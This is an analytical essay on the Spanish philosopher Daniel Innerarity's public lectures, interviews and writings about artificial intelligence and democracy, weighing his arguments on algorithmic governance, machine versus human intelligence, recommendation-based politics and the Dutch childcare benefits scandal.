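# Daniel Innerarity's interviews and public lectures on artificial intelligence and democracy

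## Innerarity, his theory, and how he explains it in public

Daniel Innerarity is a Spanish political philosopher from Bilbao who writes and lectures on what happens to democracy when governments hand decisions to computers. He is professor of political and social philosophy at the University of the Basque Country, holds a research post from Ikerbasque, the Basque science foundation, and directs the Institute of Democratic Governance. He also writes regularly for El País and La Vanguardia, according to the *Biografía de Daniel Innerarity* at danielinnerarity.es. In 2021 he began leading a new Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Democracy at the European University Institute in Florence, a postgraduate university run by EU member states. The European University Institute says the chair aims to develop a theory of democratic decision for a world in which AI mediates decisions, together with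 a "critical theory of automatic reason". Spain's economics ministry and the EU's recovery fund, NextGenerationEU, funded the chair.

He may no longer hold the chair, since the institute dates the programme from 2021 to 2025. Urteaga, in *Reseña de Innerarity, D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), still called him its holder in January 2026, as did the organisers of an Italian lecture a month later. But visiting speakers' biographies tend to go out of date, and neither source is good evidence that the post continued after its funding ended.

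Most of what Innerarity now says in public comes from his book *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025). He wrote most of it while he held the chair and finished it at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, in the philosopher Theodor Adorno's former office. In November 2024, some months before publication, it won the third Eugenio Trías Essay Prize, worth 8,000 euros. The jury liked that he avoids "catastrophic" positions, as America Reads Spanish reported in *Daniel Innerarity wins the Eugenio Trías essay prize*.

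### The problem and three ways to meet it

Innerarity writes in the introduction that the fundamental problem of AI is that people are passing more and more of their decisions to it. He approaches this problem through history. Thomas Hobbes already described the state as an artificial man, and between 1820 and 1840 European governments began to count and classify their populations on a huge scale. The historian Jon Agar traces the computer's roots to public administration. Calculation has therefore long been part of politics, but Innerarity thinks the role of the calculating device has changed. Officials used a census to help them decide, whereas an automated system may decide in their place and produce output that nobody can fully forecast. He qualifies this with "up to a point" and leaves open how much of present-day government works that way.

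In a representative democracy, power belongs to identifiable offices, and a chain of responsibility connects each of them to the voters. Systems that learn from data should trouble a democrat because they alter their own way of processing data as they train. When such a system refuses a benefit or ranks an applicant, it gets hard to say whose decision that was.

In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, scientists and technology executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on AI development. Innerarity objects that a pause would favour companies that already own large language models. He argues that rival states would not agree on binding rules and that leading firms have no reason to slow down voluntarily. Work would probably continue in secret, and research that had been fairly open would become opaque. It is also unclear to him what exactly should stop, since the same basic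 research serves medicine and energy saving. He also thinks the letter contradicts itself, because the danger cannot be so grave if six months are enough to deal with it.

That last objection is weak. He himself describes the pause as a way to gain time to agree on rules and set up supervisory bodies, and someone who wants that can consistently believe the danger is grave. The worry about secrecy is a better objection, although it counts against any rule that is hard to enforce, including rules he would like. He does credit the letter with alerting the public.

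Another response to AI is the ethics code, which Innerarity thinks restrains it too little, whereas a moratorium would restrain it too much. Institutions keep publishing similar sets of principles. His best example is a search engine that is perfectly transparent and discriminates against nobody. It would pass every ethical test, yet a single private company would still control what the public can find. An ethics code doesn't address that problem, which lies in who holds the power rather than in how anyone behaves. The argument works against codes of conduct, which he says are his target, but not against ethics in general, since many moral philosophers would count concentrated power as a moral problem.

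Innerarity himself favours what he calls a critical theory of AI, which examines the political assumptions that people have built into the technology. The name comes from the Frankfurt School, the German thinkers around Adorno and Max Horkheimer, and he borrows Horkheimer's summary of the attitude, that things need not be as they are. Older critical theorists looked for ideology, meaning something hidden that kept an unjust order in place. Innerarity thinks the ideology of the algorithmic age is mostly thoughtlessness, in that people stop asking what sort of reasoning an algorithm embodies and whether there are others.

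A campaigner for a moratorium asks whether to switch a search engine off, and someone writing an ethics code asks whether it treats its users fairly. Critical theory adds the questions of how one firm came to decide what counts as findable, who authorised that, and what other arrangement is possible. Innerarity questions the proposed remedies in the same way. He asks what transparency means before discussing how to make AI transparent, and what makes a regulation legitimate before discussing how to regulate AI.

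Innerarity wants an idea of control that regulates the digital world without restricting it so tightly that it stops being useful. He illustrates this with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited cars in England to four miles an hour in the country and two in town, and required a person to walk in front carrying a red flag. Later generations got safer cars and better rules, and found that they could control vehicles without holding them to walking pace. The example suits his purpose, but it assumes that a society can learn from its accidents, and people who ask for a pause on AI usually doubt that it will get the chance.

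Readers looking for practical steps may be disappointed. An interviewer at the Open University of Catalonia (UOC) asked him what should be done if a moratorium is unrealistic and ethics is insufficient. His answer, in UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, was an AI whose "entire life cycle involved explicit, and even political, human intervention". He did not say which institution should intervene or at what stage. Urteaga praises the book for raising more questions than it gives categorical answers, but his review is mostly a chapter-by-chapter summary, and he teaches at Innerarity's own university. The reception so far, in this review and a prize citation, has been warm but has not tested the argument much.

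### Where he has spoken, and what the records are worth

Innerarity had been giving keynotes on AI well before the book; the European University Institute's *Activities & Events* has him at the regional parliament of Aragón in November 2022. The appearances that matter most here run from January 2024 onwards, before quite different audiences:

- A United Nations audience in Santiago de Chile, 22 January 2024: a keynote at ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. ECLAC (2024) put out a press release with selected quotations in English, and there is a video.
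- The Barcelona public, 30 January 2024: a debate at CaixaForum Macaya with the philosopher Theodore Lechterman. A consultancy's notes, gutierrez-rubi.es' *¿La IA salvará la democracia o la destruirá?* (2024), paraphrase both men and link to the full video.
- Academic readers in Brazil, June 2024: a long interview in Spanish for a journal of state studies, Innerarity's *Nuevos desafíos en la era cibernética* (2024).
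- Magazine readers, April 2025: Silverio (2025) interviewed him for the Spanish magazine Ethic, and a Brazilian site republished the text in Portuguese translation.
- Conference-goers in Barcelona, November 2025: a Democracy 4All panel on whether to speed AI up, slow it down or not deploy it, which survives as a recording, the University of Barcelona's *AI in the conundrum?* (2025).
- An academic audience in Italy, 4 February 2026: a lecture with two philosophers as commentators, which the poster, the University of Macerata's *AI and Democracy* (2026), announces without any account of what he said.
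- Readers of the UOC's website: an interview that the university edited from a conversation with the political scientist Ana Sofía Cardenal. It describes the book as out "this year", so they probably talked in 2025, whenever the text went online.

The videos are the best source for Innerarity's exact words. The edited interviews are good evidence of his positions but less reliable for his phrasing. An English quotation from the Portuguese version of the Ethic interview is a translation of a translation, and at least one detail in that version looks wrong. It credits the phrase "wild problems" to someone called Robertson, but the likely source is the economist Russ Roberts, who published a book with that title in 2022. It is unclear whether Innerarity, the magazine or the translator made the mistake.

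For the press release on Innerarity's Santiago lecture, ECLAC's staff picked the lines they thought would spread, so the lecture is known for the cheerful "This is going to end well". Fourteen months later ECLAC published a chapter based on the same lecture, Innerarity's *El futuro de la democracia en la era digital* (2025), which reads very differently. In it he works through Luhmann and Foucault and coins the word "recocracia" for a democracy of recommendations, in which politics infers what people want from their digital traces. The chapter is a scholarly rewriting of the lecture, not a transcript, but the contrast suggests that some of the simplicity of Innerarity's public statements comes from his editors.

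The Barcelona notes are the roughest of the lot as a text. They are also unusually useful, because Lechterman was there to argue back.

### Putting it plainly

Some of the simplicity is Innerarity's own, though, and one example shows what is lost. When Cardenal asked him to define algorithmic governance in simple terms, he gave a clear definition that is easy to repeat. In UOC's version, he said it is political decision-making carried out through algorithms, designed to manage complexity beyond human capacity.

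The book has a chapter on the subject, but Innerarity had already published what looks like the same argument in a journal article, *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* (2024). Its abstract matches Urteaga's quotations from the chapter almost word for word. He begins with bureaucracy, arguing that states invented standard procedures so that less would depend on an official's whim, and that algorithms continue that effort with more data. He takes seriously two promises made for algorithms. The first is objectivity, meaning decisions free of bias and party interest. The second, which he calls subjectivity, is that government will finally know what each citizen wants and adjust its services accordingly. He thinks algorithms do help with tasks such as allocating resources or analysing large amounts of data.

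Innerarity then argues that an algorithm can only pursue a goal that somebody has already chosen. His example is the system that assigns pupils to New York City's schools. It can satisfy as many families' preferences as possible, aim for a balanced social mix in every school, or trade one off against the other, and there are good reasons for each option. The software will optimise whichever goal it is given, but choosing the goal is a value judgement, and he wants the people affected to take part in it. He also argues that algorithmic governance can be democratic only when the people have expressly authorised its goals and procedures in a political act, and that detailed knowledge of their preferences is no substitute.

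The UOC definition leaves out almost all of this. It omits the history, including the idea that many complaints about algorithms are old complaints about officials, as well as the two promises and the condition of popular consent. The most important omission is the distinction between ends and means. In the article, Innerarity reserves the word "political" for questions that only value judgements can settle, and he denies that algorithms can settle them. By that standard, "political decision-making carried out through algorithms" comes close to describing something he believes impossible. Someone who knew only the short version might reasonably but wrongly conclude that he expects machines to take over politics, or that he objects to a computer that plans bus routes. He told Cardenal that the book sets out conditions and limits, but he did not explain them.

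He treats opacity, where nobody can find out the reasons for a decision, in much the same way. For UOC, he contrasted a bureaucrat, whom people can at least ask for an explanation, with a machine, from which one would be hard to get, and said that he distinguishes several types of opacity. In his eighth chapter, he identifies these as intentional, objective and emergent.

The Brazilian interview offers the closest comparison, because Innerarity answers questions there too, but at length. His answers run to several paragraphs, and one includes a scholar's surname in brackets, which suggests that he wrote at least part of them. Asked about the mismatch between fast technology and slow government, he describes a dilemma in which governments fall behind if they keep to their procedures, but if they hurry, they tend to move decisions to expert committees and other nimble bodies that fewer people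 have voted for. He grants that there are good reasons to correct the slowness, but says that politics needs a certain leisure for free discussion and would lose legitimacy without it. A year later, he told Silverio that the old debate between right and left had given way to one between haste and deliberation. That memorable line makes the choice look easier than his answer in the Brazilian interview did.

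Something similar happens with his most frequent contrast, between human and machine intelligence. In Santiago he told his audience, as ECLAC quotes him, that "machines and humans think in very different ways" and that people overrate the one and underrate the other. His usual argument is that machines lack common sense, the ability to grasp a context and cope with incomplete information. He gave the Brazilian readers the same thesis but added what he calls Tesler's theorem: whenever a machine does something new, people decide that it was mere calculation and never properly human. Arithmetic, for example, stopped being a mark of intelligence when calculators arrived. Innerarity finds this interesting because it forces human beings to keep redefining themselves. But it is hard to reconcile with the short version of his thesis, in which the border between the two intelligences seems fixed.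 At CaixaForum Macaya the doubt came from an opponent, Lechterman, who said that researchers were already making progress on models that incorporate emotions. According to gutierrez-rubi.es, Innerarity allowed that his position could change if such models succeed.

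## Why he says human and machine intelligence differ in kind

Innerarity's confidence that democracy will outlast AI rests on a contrast between two kinds of intelligence. At CaixaForum Macaya, according to the notes on gutierrez-rubi.es, he concluded that democracy will survive because humans and machines know things so differently that people will remain essential to a number of political tasks. Step by step, the argument runs:

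1. Machines decide well when a problem is well structured, with plentiful data, a clear goal, little ambiguity and stable conditions.
2. Humans do better than machines when a problem is ill structured, with little data, a disputed or unclear goal, ambiguity and several possible solutions.
3. Political questions are mostly ill structured.
4. So machines will not take over politics.

According to ECLAC, Innerarity told an audience in Santiago that "a machine can decide" when data are plentiful, conditions are steady, and the problem has clear inputs and outputs and a yes-or-no answer. He said "we humans have to do it" when data are scarce, the objective is unclear and the problem is ambiguous. He also said that an algorithm cannot address political matters that are ambiguous and controversial.

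In the Ethic interview, Silverio asked whether leaving political decisions to AI would be desirable, regardless of whether it is possible. Innerarity answered the slightly different question of what humans and machines are each good at. He said machines decide excellently when there is plenty of data and little ambiguity or uncertainty, while humans do better when a problem is badly structured. This is weaker than his claim in Santiago that humans "have to" decide, which presumably means that machines can't. If humans only do better, a machine could still do the job badly, or catch up.

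He called the ill-structured kind "wild problems". He probably took the phrase from Roberts's *Wild Problems* (2022), which gives private examples such as whom to marry, whether to have children and where to live. Roberts told The Hub, a Canadian website, that data and analytical techniques do not help with a wild problem and may mislead. His example of a tame problem was getting from Toronto to Rochester, for which there is a recipe. In a passage of the book that Econlib quotes, Roberts adds that people facing a wild problem cannot see the pleasure and pain each path would bring, and that the choice shapes who they become.

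Innerarity extends the idea of wild problems from private life to government, where it applies fairly well. A country deciding whether to leave an international union can't look up how its citizens will feel about the decision in twenty years. But Roberts defines wild problems by the limits of measurement, which doesn't imply that people are good at them. A couple deciding whether to have children may be no better than a computer at predicting how it will turn out. The concept therefore supports the claim that machines have no special advantage with such problems, but it doesn't show that humans have one.

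### A benefits claim and the rule behind it

In an interview with UOC, Innerarity mentioned a case from the Netherlands. Some migrants with poor Dutch made a mistake, an algorithm interpreted it as fraud, and the benefits system rejected their application. He said a human would have understood at once.

By his own criteria, checking benefit applications for fraud looks like work for a machine. A benefits office has plenty of data from old applications, the input is a form, the output is yes or no, and the rules don't change from week to week. Under the Santiago test a machine could decide these cases, but by his account it decided them badly. The problem only looked well structured, because fraud depends on intent, which a form does not record. The failure fits his general view, since the process lacked someone who grasped the context. But it also makes his checklist less useful as a guide,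 because an official who followed it might well have bought the software.

A human might not have understood either. Officials also turn people away over badly completed forms, and Innerarity's own account of bureaucracy begins with states trying to depend less on an official's whim.

The single form raises the larger question of how many honest families a state may wrongly accuse to catch one cheat. Better data can show how many errors of each kind a given threshold will produce, but not which kind is worse. Voters disagree about the goal, several answers are defensible, and a country may change its mind after a scandal or a budget crisis. This is the kind of question Innerarity calls political. His argument is strongest here because no fact settles the question for anyone, but that doesn't show that humans have a special ability to answer it.

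In a short journal article, *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), Innerarity grants that people are full of biases but argues that every bias has a useful side. He thinks humans decide relatively well on scarce information because for most of history they had to survive with little of it. That may explain why people are quick to size up a stranger or a storm, but it is much less clear that it prepares anyone to set a fraud threshold for a whole country.

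### Routine work and creative work

Innerarity also told Silverio that machines can be faster and more efficient at routine, predictable tasks but help little with creative and inductive ones. He seems to equate this distinction with the one between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Two Google DeepMind systems that predate the interview suggest that the two distinctions are not the same.

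His view of well-structured problems has held up and, if anything, was too cautious. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In a blind test in 2020, many of its predictions came close to laboratory measurements. The task met his criteria, because AlphaFold could learn from a large public archive of known structures and there was a definite shape to get right, but few people would call the work routine.

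The remark about creative tasks has held up less well. In December 2023 Google DeepMind published results from FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes short programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best ones for the model to build on. It found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known. A cap set is a collection of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The machine therefore helped a good deal with a creative problem, but the problem was also well structured, because the goal was clear and anyone can count the points and check for lines.

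Most creative work, such as writing a novel or drafting a pension reform, has no automatic score. If Innerarity had this in mind, the difficulty comes from the unclear goal rather than from the creativity. His political argument doesn't need the claim about creativity and would be easier to defend without it.

Neither result tests the claim that humans do better on ill-structured problems, and such a test would be hard to design. Scoring two decision-makers requires some agreement about what a good answer is, which people lack when they dispute the goal. Innerarity could reply that people recognise poor political judgement without that agreement, and they do, although they mostly see it in their opponents.

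### Common sense

When Cardenal asked for the one key difference between human and machine intelligence, Innerarity chose common sense. He told UOC that it is hard to explain but easy to understand. People grasp the context and fill in the gaps, while for machines "everything has to be spelled out". This definition combines two abilities he had treated separately at Macaya a year or more earlier. One was a rudimentary common sense, which lets people understand context, emotions, humour and irony. The other was the capacity to get by in inexact situations with little information.

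Innerarity gives a longer list in the contents of the book's first chapter, which names seven traits of human knowledge: common sense, reflexivity, implicit knowledge, inexactness, learning, economy and bodily intelligence. These traits are different enough that a machine might acquire some without the others. A system without a body, for example, may still get a joke. So when he tells an interviewer that machines lack common sense, the listener can't tell which of the seven traits he would concede first that machines could have.

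In the 2023 article, Innerarity gives a more technical account of what is missing, based on the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and philosophers have since widened into a puzzle about relevance. Someone who moves a birthday party indoors because of rain knows to bring the cake and doesn't stop to consider the colour of the neighbour's car. A program that works from explicit rules must somehow get the information that the cake matters and the car doesn't. Innerarity thinks algorithms cannot determine what is relevant outside the domain someone has defined for them. He considers this limit very important because politics, unlike administration, has to deal with situations nobody foresaw.

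This is a reasonable account of older, rule-based software. He describes algorithms as working through "if… then" trees and a logic of zeros and ones that is the opposite of ambiguity. The journal received the article in July 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, and its description of algorithms is dated. Binary code doesn't limit a program to yes or no, since the same zeros and ones can store a probability of 0.6 or a poem with two meanings. Large language models learn much of what to treat as relevant from the text they train on, without anybody writing it down as rules.

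His example of the child and the cat has a similar weakness. He writes that a child can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures, while a machine needs an enormous number. But the child has already spent years looking at the world, and a trained model can also learn a new category from a few examples. It would be fairer to compare a whole childhood with a whole training run. The child is probably still more economical, and economy is one of the seven traits, but this is a difference in degree.

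Innerarity's claim that machines need everything spelled out is out of date. People send chatbots vague, misspelt and half-finished requests, and the chatbots often guess correctly what they meant. They also guess wrongly, sometimes without any sign that something was missing. What remains of his point is about reliability, as when he told Silverio that machines are not very trustworthy where a solution needs empathy, common sense and a view of the whole. That is a sensible worry about giving them power over people. But it doesn't establish a difference in kind, which is supposed to be permanent, because reliability can improve with each new model.

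### Calculation and Tesler's theorem

People who expect AI to overtake humans often predict a date. In *La inteligencia de la inteligencia artificial*, Innerarity (2020) recalls that the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2029. In the Brazilian interview, Innerarity declines to argue about dates. He thinks the forecasters consider only analytical capacity, the instrumental part of intelligence, and treat it as the whole. Human intelligence also includes comprehension and reflection, and people exercise it within a history that calculation leaves out. If human and machine intelligence are different, they may not be rivals, and one may not threaten to replace the other.

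Innerarity is right that a system could surpass people at calculation without surpassing them at everything. But his conclusion of "no substitution" doesn't follow. Cars replaced horses without galloping, because most people just wanted to get somewhere. Similarly, a ministry that needs thousands of decisions quickly may not care whether the system that made them understood anything.

He then cites Tesler's theorem, named after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and suggests why people keep dismissing a machine's latest feat as mere calculation. He says they know that human intelligence is not a specific thing, neither a defined function nor even the sum of their capacities. On that view, a machine could master arithmetic, then chess, then translation, and none of these skills would count as intelligence itself.

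Tesler's theorem weakens his own position more than he acknowledges, because his political argument depends on a specific ability that machines lack, and the theorem is a reason to doubt any ability he might name. If he names understanding irony, for example, machines may come to master it, and people may then stop counting it as a mark of intelligence, as happened with arithmetic. If he names no ability, on the grounds that human intelligence isn't a list of functions, no machine can ever refute him, but he is also no longer making a claim about what machines will be unable to do in a parliament or a ministry.

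He might answer that he welcomes this, since he values the theorem for pushing people to redefine themselves. That attitude suits a philosopher of human nature, but it is awkward for someone reassuring the public that human and machine intelligence will remain distinct. The idea also predates the answer in which he cites the theorem. His lead-up sentence, about AI forcing people to redefine what knowledge means, appears almost word for word in the 2020 article, more than two years before ChatGPT.

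### How strong is "impossible"?

In that same article Innerarity asked which properties of human intelligence AI had not yet managed to imitate, and he described its limits as ones that people were trying to overcome. By 2023 he no longer treated those limits as temporary. In *The epistemic impossibility*, he argues that AI is by its very nature unsuited to running politics, "whatever its evolutionary state". He is answering people who admit that AI cannot do this today but think that it could with better data or more powerful computers. He stresses that his claim is about what AI is able to do, not a moral prohibition.

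This is a much stronger claim than the one he made in Ethic, where he said only that humans are better equipped for one class of problem. If the stronger claim were true, nobody would need to keep checking the argument against new models. But he gives little support for extending it to every future state of the technology. Most of his evidence concerns how algorithms worked when he was writing, which can't show that their weaknesses are permanent.

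He also qualifies the word "impossibility" almost as soon as he introduces it. He writes that a government could hand politics over to AI, but that "it would lead to a series of bad decisions". He holds only that AI could not take over politics and improve on it. That claim is easier to defend, and it ought to worry people who heard only the cheerful version in Santiago. If machines are worse at politics, they should not take over, but they still might. Governments sometimes adopt a worse system because it is cheaper or quicker, and Innerarity himself told UOC that the growing use of algorithms in decisions is "unstoppable".

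At the Macaya debate, Lechterman, who holds a UNESCO chair in the ethics and governance of AI, raised a difficulty for the stronger claim. He thought that emotional models were already bringing machines much closer to the human brain. Innerarity could have answered, as the article had almost a year earlier, that technical progress makes no difference. Instead, in the notes on gutierrez-rubi.es, he concedes that success might change his position and laments the "mania" for making machines copy humans.

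The concession is inconsistent with the article, because a limit of principle would hold whatever state the technology reached, and no successful model could move it. The notes are a paraphrase, so he may have conceded less than they suggest, perhaps only that he would think again. Still, the concession is the more reasonable position, because it means evidence could settle whether human and machine intelligence differ in kind. Lechterman's objection is not decisive either. A model that reads emotions well may still judge badly what a fair pension is, and resembling the human brain more closely does not guarantee political wisdom.

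Innerarity kept the thesis in his 2025 book. The headings of chapter 14 closely match those of the article, although the title no longer includes "impossibility" and he now calls the subject epistemic reasons for democratic "resistance". In the introduction, he still dismisses the letter calling for a moratorium as describing a fictitious world, partly because its signatories think AI could defeat human intelligence.

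Innerarity also makes an argument in the article that does not depend on humans being superior to machines. He writes that politics begins when people have consulted the experts and exhausted the available data and it is still not clear what to do. Somebody then has to decide, and others must be able to challenge and reverse the decision. He adds that democracies usually decide better than their rivals, but that their legitimacy comes from the people's authorisation rather than the quality of their decisions. He says this would be true even if algorithms could take control of the entire decision-making process. A machine with excellent common sense would still need somebody to authorise it to govern. Innerarity could therefore accept everything Lechterman says about emotional models and still object to government by machine, though he could no longer promise that it will not happen.

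## Why he says data about people cannot replace democratic decisions

Elections are a slow and crude way for people to authorise anything, and people already leave a far more detailed record of their wants whenever they shop, search or travel. A government could read that record instead of asking. Innerarity calls this kind of politics a democracy of recommendations. As he explained it to UOC, it applies to politics the recommendation systems of platforms such as Amazon. Software infers what people "really" want from their digital traces, "without ideological mediation", so no party or manifesto stands between the trace and the policy. He considers it an inadequate substitute for democracy, and across his interviews and articles he gives three reasons:

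1. The preferences that software infers from behaviour are not what people want on reflection.
2. Data record the past, so they miss the moments when people break with it.
3. A democracy forms a common will in public, which takes more than adding up private interests.

### What the traces miss

In *El gobierno de los algoritmos* (2025), Innerarity distinguishes what people want from what they want to want. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning may want to be someone who goes to bed earlier, but the platform records what they watch and recommends another video. He writes that a government that worked like the platform would satisfy many desires, but people would partly give up thinking about those desires.

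In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, a report for UNESCO, Innerarity (2024) contrasts the implicit wants that markets serve with the explicit, reflective demands that politics answers, but he admits that real voters and politicians often behave otherwise. Because votes can be thoughtless too, his argument can't depend on their being wiser than purchases. It is stronger if it rests on voters knowing that they are voting. For example, someone who buys a diesel car because it is cheap has not agreed to weaker rules on exhaust fumes.

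He put the point more strongly to UOC, saying that what people want "depends on what they say they want" and not on what anyone infers. Taken literally, this is false because people often misreport what they want, but it works better as a claim about who has the authority to decide. A close friend may correctly predict that someone will accept a job offer but can't accept it for them. Read that way, the objection holds however accurate the inferences become.

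Innerarity told Silverio that predictive technology can only use past data, because no data about the future exist. He granted that people are generally predictable, but said a political system has to leave room for them to act out of character. In the UNESCO report, he calls predictive algorithms "very conservative" because they are based on the assumption that the future will repeat the past.

Data about what people do now is a poor guide to options that don't exist yet. A town without a tram has no data about people taking the tram. Its residents drive, so a planner who relies on data about their travel widens the road, and people then drive more. The planner could ask residents whether they would like a tram, but that means consulting them instead of relying on the data. This is a better objection than saying that data only records the past, because an election result does too, and by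 the end of a four-year term it is older than most of the data on a voter's phone. A system that read fresh data every morning might detect a change of mood long before the next vote.

The most political of his three reasons is that data about individuals cannot supply a common will. He told Silverio that democracy is a space where people reflect on their decisions and on whether these are compatible with other people's. For example, ten neighbours may each want to park outside their own door. None of their data will contain the idea that a playground would be better if everyone gave up a space. People usually reach that idea by talking to each other. He told Cardenal that simply adding up people's interests often harms them or gives them a worse result than they could have had.

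### Avatars and data at CaixaForum Macaya

In the Barcelona debate Lechterman described two schemes that would put such ideas into practice, and Innerarity answered both.

The physicist César Hidalgo wants to give every citizen a software avatar. He starts from low participation. In his TED talk, transcribed in Amara's *A bold idea to replace politicians*, he puts median turnout at 67 per cent in presidential elections around the world and 42 per cent in elections to the European Parliament. Voting online has not solved this. In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo recalls that when Madrid let its residents decide how to spend some 30 million euros, only a few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. He concludes that people lack time and attention rather than ways to participate.

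The avatar, which he also calls a digital twin, would save them the time. Its owner answers questionnaires and may share reading habits, purchases or social media activity. The owner picks an algorithm from an open market, and it combines these data with information about a bill to predict how the owner would vote. If the prediction is wrong, the owner corrects it. Owners can withdraw their data or switch algorithms at any time. Adding up the predictions gives an estimate of the support the bill would have had if all the users had voted on it directly.

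According to gutierrez-rubi.es, the avatars would meet, negotiate public policy and replace politicians completely. Hidalgo's own proposal is more modest than this account or the title of his talk suggests. He proposes trials with no legal force, in which the avatars would at first only vote on bills written by politicians. He denies wanting to replace existing democracies, and hopes that the votes of a "congress of avatars" would start conversations. He also thought the technology was not ready. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle.

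Innerarity objected at Macaya that avatars could know everyone's preferences and still not reach a solution. Technical staff often meet knowing each other's full positions and fail to agree, and then politicians have to negotiate. He also thought the scheme would depoliticise people, because democracy is more than a negotiation between interests. It creates a public space where people can compare those interests and make common decisions.

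The remark about technical staff is true, but it shows only that knowing positions isn't enough. A designer could respond by making the avatars better negotiators. Nothing in the example explains why software couldn't learn to trade a concession on parking for one on playgrounds.

An avatar that kept asking its owner's views would largely avoid Innerarity's objections about inference and past data, because the owner would state their preferences and could report any change of mind. His point about public space is harder to answer. Each owner would still consult a machine in private, and nobody would have to hear from the neighbour who stands to lose. A designer could have the avatar pass on the neighbour's arguments, which would turn it into a discussion forum that Innerarity would have no obvious reason to oppose. But the owner would then be spending evenings on bills again, and Hidalgo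 wanted avatars in order to save that time. An avatar that asked less often would save time but would have to guess more of its owner's preferences.

This comparison is a little unfair to Hidalgo. Most citizens today neither vote on bills nor discuss them, and a member of parliament guesses their wishes from less evidence than an avatar would have. Innerarity could borrow Lechterman's reply in *The Perfect Politician* that representatives have to compete for their constituents' approval and are in principle accountable to all of them equally. In Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?*, Lechterman adds that the experts who design the avatars' algorithms would become the real kingmakers. Hidalgo wants his open market to prevent this, but by his own account people lack the time and attention that comparing algorithms requires.

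The other scheme is data democracy, in which an AI processes data about everyone's preferences and proposes policies to match. The Macaya notes attribute the idea to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but this looks like a mix-up, since Lechterman's own chapter credits the writer Jamie Susskind.

Harari (2017), in *Homo Deus*, a talk about his book of that name, used the word "dataism" for something broader, a worldview that gives authority to data, but he did not recommend it. He began with Amazon's book recommendations. An e-reader already records which pages people read slowly and where they stop. With face recognition it could tell when they laugh, and with sensors on the body it could measure how each sentence affects their blood pressure. Amazon could then advise them on what to study, whom to date and whom to vote for. Harari said it would only have to do better than the average person,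 who makes terrible mistakes. He ended by calling these developments possibilities, not forecasts, and told his audience they could still do something about them.

Innerarity objected to data democracy, arguing that people's preferences don't always match what they aspire to be, that passing circumstances may shape those preferences, and that the data would all concern past behaviour. Lechterman agrees with much of this. He thinks binge-watching and impulse buying may reveal people's vices more than their values, and adds that some people would still want to dominate others after thinking it over.

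Innerarity's reply works against a system that copies behaviour, but less well against Harari's adviser, which starts from the fact that people regret their choices and might learn to predict that regret. If Amazon could tell voters which party they would be glad to have chosen ten years later, it would be tracking something close to what they want on reflection. Innerarity then has to argue instead that voters may take the advice but still have the authority to decide how to vote.

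He also has to reject the idea that parliaments exist to process data. In a passage from his book quoted in Out of My Gord's *What If We Let AI Vote?*, Harari suggests that elections and parliaments might become obsolete because "they don't process data efficiently enough". Eubanks (2025), in *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a book review in Nature, calls the idea that democracy is an information system a "thorny premise". Innerarity answers in the UNESCO report that democratic politics not only processes information but also interprets it among people who disagree.

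### Opacity and the Dutch benefits scandal

People can hardly authorise or challenge a decision if they can't find out how the government reached it. Innerarity told UOC that algorithms introduce a "radical opacity", and that each type of opacity calls for its own level of transparency. He did not elaborate there, but his three labels (intentional, objective and emergent) suggest how this might work. If a company keeps a scoring formula secret, a law can require it to show the formula to an inspector. If the formula is public but too complicated for the applicant, somebody has to explain the decision in plain words, because publishing more of the formula won't help. And if a system has learned patterns that its own builders can't follow, people can sensibly demand tests of its results and a right to a fresh decision. Harari gives an example of this last case, in which a bank refuses a loan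 and can only tell the customer that the algorithm rejected the application and tends to be right.

In the UNESCO report, Innerarity asks for audits, explanations and "contestability", meaning that people can challenge a decision. He also wants public agencies and civil society groups to monitor the systems.

He is less careful with his Dutch example, the language mistake that a human would supposedly have understood. He is almost certainly referring to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

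The official findings differ from this account. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality, including as an indicator in its risk model. An applicant with perfect Dutch but a foreign passport could therefore look suspicious too. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report *Unprecedented Injustice*. Officials had read the law so strictly that parents who missed a document or a small payment had to repay a whole year's benefit, and judges had upheld that reading for years.

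People were involved at every stage. Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) how staff manually reviewed the applications that the model had scored as risky, although nobody told them why the scores were high. In one of the worst episodes, in 2014, fraud investigators stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency.

So Innerarity blames the machine too much and expects too much of the human. His remark was a quick answer in an interview, and some of the families may well have made mistakes because of the language. But the actual case supports his views on opacity better than his version of it does. When parents asked for their files, some got pages with most of the text blacked out. That opacity was intentional and had nothing to do with machine learning. The reviewers were given a score with no explanation and a rule that allowed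 no exceptions, so it is hard to see what their common sense could have done. In their introduction to a journal issue on AI and democracy, Innerarity, Colomina Saló and Cantero Gamito (2024) report one contributor's view that European law requires meaningful human involvement in automated decisions but does too little about the quality of the supervision. That view fits the Dutch case much better than his remark to UOC does.

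### Cardenal's objections

Cardenal asked Innerarity at UOC whether he might cause confusion by naming things that had not happened yet. He answered that algorithmic decision-making was on its way and gave the Dutch case as proof. He called a democracy of recommendations "more utopian", but said it would not surprise him if people with technological power dreamed of imposing one. The Dutch case isn't evidence of that, because a fraud model estimates who is likely to cheat, and nobody used it to find out what citizens wanted. Chatbots have at least stood for office, including one that challenged Vladimir Putin in 2018, but none had won when Lechterman wrote his chapter. Innerarity's wish to prepare the arguments early is still reasonable, because a ministry can buy software faster than a country can debate it.

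Cardenal then pointed out that radio and television had influenced people's opinions too, and asked whether the fully autonomous citizen was just a useful fiction. Innerarity talked about digital hysteria and described his book as a sedative, which doesn't answer the question. He could have answered that his objection to inferred preferences assumes only that people sometimes reconsider what they want, which they can do without being free of all influence. In the UNESCO report he accepts that people's choices often follow social norms, and he describes freedom as the aspiration to change one's past self.

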